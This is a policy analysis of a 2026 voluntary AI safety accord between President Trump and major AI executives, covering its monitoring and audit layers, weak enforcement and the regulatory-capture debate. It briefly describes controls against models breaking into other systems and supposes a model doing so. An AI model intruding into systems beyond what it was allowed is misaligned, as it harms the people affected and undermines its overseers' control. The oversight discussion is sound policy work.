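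The signers were Zuckerberg, Huang, Amodei, Musk for xAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and several others came to the lunch but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Trump called the document "almost like a constitution" and "morally binding".

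He also told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other", according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. Under the accord, however, no company can inspect or punish another. Each company checks itself and chooses its own auditor, and the six promised only to meet regularly to set standards and best practices.

### What they promised, compared with what they had asked for

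The accord consists of four "layers of controls and audits". Each company will monitor its models during training and use for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and will make sure the models do not break into other systems. An internal team will check that these controls work, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator will check them again. An independent board committee will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

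The signers set no dates or penalties. They did not adopt a common way of testing models, and the government does not appoint the auditors, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. The text printed in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) does say that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

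OpenAI had requested mandatory rules and got only that sentence. Amodei had proposed evaluators who work inside the lab. He got an outside evaluator, but one who visits once a year would satisfy the text. Zuckerberg had wanted no collective slowdown and fully got his wish, since the four layers don't address the speed of development or cooperation with other countries.

The accord also added little to what some signers already did. The labs tested their own models and published safety assessments, and California's SB 53 required safety plans from the largest developers. OpenAI had a board safety committee and had given METR six days of access. The third layer could be a real change for a company without an outside evaluator.

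The accord gives the government a smaller role than Trump's June order, which called for a voluntary system for officials to examine models before release. Crowell & Moring sees the accord as a move away from government review. An auditor now does work that a government tester might have done, and the lab selects and presumably pays the auditor.

The form of the agreement may explain its weak terms as much as its author does. Zuckerberg told reporters he wanted an accord "that the whole industry could come to". Suppose the strictest texts that five companies would sign rate 8, 7, 6, 4 and 2 on an invented scale from 0 to 10. A voluntary text that all five will sign can be no stricter than 2, while a law that needs the support of only three could reach 6. By choosing a voluntary agreement with everyone, Trump gave the most reluctant signer the greatest say over the terms, regardless of who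 drafted them. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign even this text, though their reasons are not public.

Amodei may have signed the accord without being satisfied with it. Four days earlier, the D.C. Circuit had upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, and the company was preparing to list its shares. Signing committed him to little that Anthropic wasn't already doing, and refusing in front of the president could have hurt the company.

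| Decision | What each side wanted | Who held the information | What each could withhold | Who prevailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2026: slow development together? | Amodei, Altman and Musk for; Zuckerberg and the president against | Labs | President: legal backing. Labs: their own restraint | State, with Meta's agreement |
| Sept: binding national rules? | OpenAI for, president against | Labs | President: his signature on a law. Labs: very little | State |
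| Sept: terms of the accord | Zuckerberg: terms that all could sign. Amodei: stronger scrutiny | Labs | Each company: its signature | Company (Meta), with the president's agreement |
| Dec: set dates? | Task force: dates. Companies: no stated objection | Labs | Government: goodwill. Companies: compliance | Neither (agreed) |

### From October to December

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton. Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). The group adopted its charter at a meeting on 15 October, starting a 120-day period to settle how the government should handle AI. It discussed no new laws or rules at that meeting, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

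The force did agree to commission a report on AI's risks from the president's science advisers. If those advisers are the council on which Zuckerberg and Huang sit, the two executives who did most to arrange the accord will also help write the report on the risks the accord is supposed to address.

According to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026), Clayton may let the industry set up a self-regulatory organization. American stockbrokers have one that writes rules and disciplines members, but the Securities and Exchange Commission, which Clayton used to chair, has to approve the rules. An AI version without a regulator overseeing it would be much weaker.

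The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. Its founding memorandum, described in The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, is mostly about foreign states, criminals and fraudsters who misuse AI. The task force will also advise on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". It can ask prosecutors to notify it when they want to open an AI investigation and before they bring charges. This could prevent duplicated work or give political appointees an early chance to stop a case against a lab.

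The accord's first deadlines came on 3 December, more than two months after the lunch. CNA reports that the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. By the same day they are to announce how they will introduce controls that monitor the alignment of their models. They have until 31 January 2027 to adopt minimum standards for internal controls, and they "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then. The companies will therefore hire auditors up to a month before adopting the standards the auditors might judge them against.

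These dates also affect what counts as a breach. A company without an auditor in early December had not broken any promise, because its deadline had not passed. Anthropic disclosed the visa-form incidents nine days after it signed, but they happened in May and August, before it signed. If a model broke into someone's computers today, that would plainly violate the first layer, but the only sanction would be embarrassment or the president's anger.

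Congress could attach a real penalty to the accord. The House was in recess when the executives met Trump, and the Senate was about to leave to campaign. Democrats then won at least 54 Senate seats and 252 House seats in November, according to an early count in Novak's *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This*. With exactly those numbers and every member voting, they would need six Republican senators to pass an ordinary law. To override a Trump veto, they would need 13 Republicans in the Senate and 38 in the House.

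Investigations do not require such a majority. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) predicts that the new majorities will look into what the companies did over the past two years. Three days after the lunch, Gold wrote in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (2026) that industry leaders were already bracing for a Democratic Congress. Some executives may have signed the accord partly to have an answer ready for hostile committee chairs.

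### Whether the industry captured the decision

Novak, who writes for Gizmodo, thinks the executives worked with Trump to get "the best regulatory treatment", which under this president means no regulation. The accord's origin supports this view. An executive who opposed a collective slowdown wrote the terms, another helped promote them, and the president signed a document that imposed nothing on either executive.

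The order of events weakens this account, because Trump had rejected guardrails about ten days before Zuckerberg sat down next to Johnson. Like the official in the first Northlight example, he did not need a company to change his mind. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vance also preferred working with the companies to regulating them. If Zuckerberg changed anything, he may have moved the president slightly toward oversight, from no guardrails to voluntary ones.

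This defence of the president could fail in two ways. Huang and Sacks had been advising him for more than a year, so industry persuasion may have shaped the opinion he held in September. That would be closer to Kwak's cultural capture than to anything that happened at the dinner. Or the accord may have replaced something stronger that the administration was preparing after the summer's incidents. Trump did say on the day that he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety. A draft order from September with binding terms would be the best evidence of capture.

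One could also see the episode as the reverse of capture, since two leading labs asked the government to do more and it refused. The people who signed disagreed with one another, which Basu (2026) obscures in *Trump, Big AI go all-in together* by treating Trump and the companies as partners in one bet that voluntary safeguards will suffice.

How much we can learn from the refusal depends on whether the labs wanted what they asked for. A lab risks little by publicly calling for regulation that the president has already ruled out. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to want national rules, since they could override stricter state laws. But it made a real sacrifice when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra the day before the lunch because the model had failed internal safety tests. The cancellation suggests that OpenAI's concern is sincere, but it also supports Zuckerberg's argument that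 companies can restrain themselves.

A 2027 bill that made the four layers compulsory, added fines and let the government choose the auditors would be a better test. If OpenAI and Anthropic lobbied for it without demanding that it cancel state laws, it would be hard to accuse them of bluffing. If they opposed it, Novak's view would look much stronger.

### The argument that safety rules protect large companies

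David Sacks and other critics of Anthropic suspect that labs ask for safety rules to keep out smaller competitors. If audits and paperwork cost every developer $20 million a year, a lab with revenue of $40 billion would spend 0.05% of it on compliance, while a start-up with revenue of $40 million would spend 50%. Protection from new rivals was second on Stigler's list of what an industry wants from the state.

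The burden would go beyond money. A legal duty to monitor models in use could rule out open release altogether, because a developer that publishes its model's weights can't monitor how others use them. That would hurt many small firms and universities that build on open models.

Lawmakers can reduce the danger by exempting small developers, as California did. A rule can also be worth having even if large companies profit from it, as with required drug trials.

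A slower pace is harder to explain as a way of protecting the leading labs. If a ceiling on ability stops the best lab while the others catch up, the leader loses its advantage, which is one of the aims of Plan A. A licence for each new training run would favour established labs, which would know the officials and could afford the application. The suspicion is therefore stronger against some forms of Amodei's proposal than against others, and he has not given the details needed to settle it.

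The accord binds only the companies that signed it, so it does not protect them from competition by start-ups. The risk is that the six signers could later write standards that suit their own way of working, and Congress could then make those standards compulsory for everyone, as the sentence about codifying allows. Evidence of this would be a standard that small developers find costly and outside experts find useless, or large labs lobbying against an exemption. Neither had appeared by early December.

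Of these explanations, the president's own view best accounts for the refusal of binding rules, and Zuckerberg's authorship for the terms of the voluntary ones. Carpenter and Moss would require much more evidence before calling this capture, including proof that the companies' efforts caused the refusal.

### What happens to a scenario when the companies disagree

In *AI 2027*, the trailing companies ask for regulation in July 2027, and the president sides with the leading company. In September 2026, the people asking for limits, including Amodei and Altman, ran some of the most advanced labs. The president sided with Zuckerberg, whose position matched his own, even though Amodei and Altman had better models.

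A story with one dominant company can hardly show this. When the president nods at OpenBrain's case against a pause, it looks as though the company persuaded him. Had a second chief executive in the room argued for China's treaty, readers could see that the president was choosing between advisers, and they would credit OpenBrain with less. The scene also gives the wish for speed to the company. In September the labs' leaders wanted at least the ability to slow down, and the president was the one who wouldn't touch the brakes. (They did keep training models while they said so.)

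Disagreement among the companies would help a president with the opposite view just as much. Someone elected to carry out Plan A could quote Amodei's essay and OpenAI's request against Meta, and tell voters that even the industry wanted rules. Plan A assumes that companies will go along, which is therefore somewhat easier to believe of Anthropic than of Meta. Scenario writers should also decide what each company wants, including the ones that are behind, before they decide what "the industry" gets.

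Meta might lose its influence if the gap between the companies grew. In September 2026 Trump could listen to Zuckerberg without giving up access to anyone's model. The president in *AI 2027* needs OpenBrain's lead in cyberwarfare, so he would have more to lose by taking a competitor's advice.
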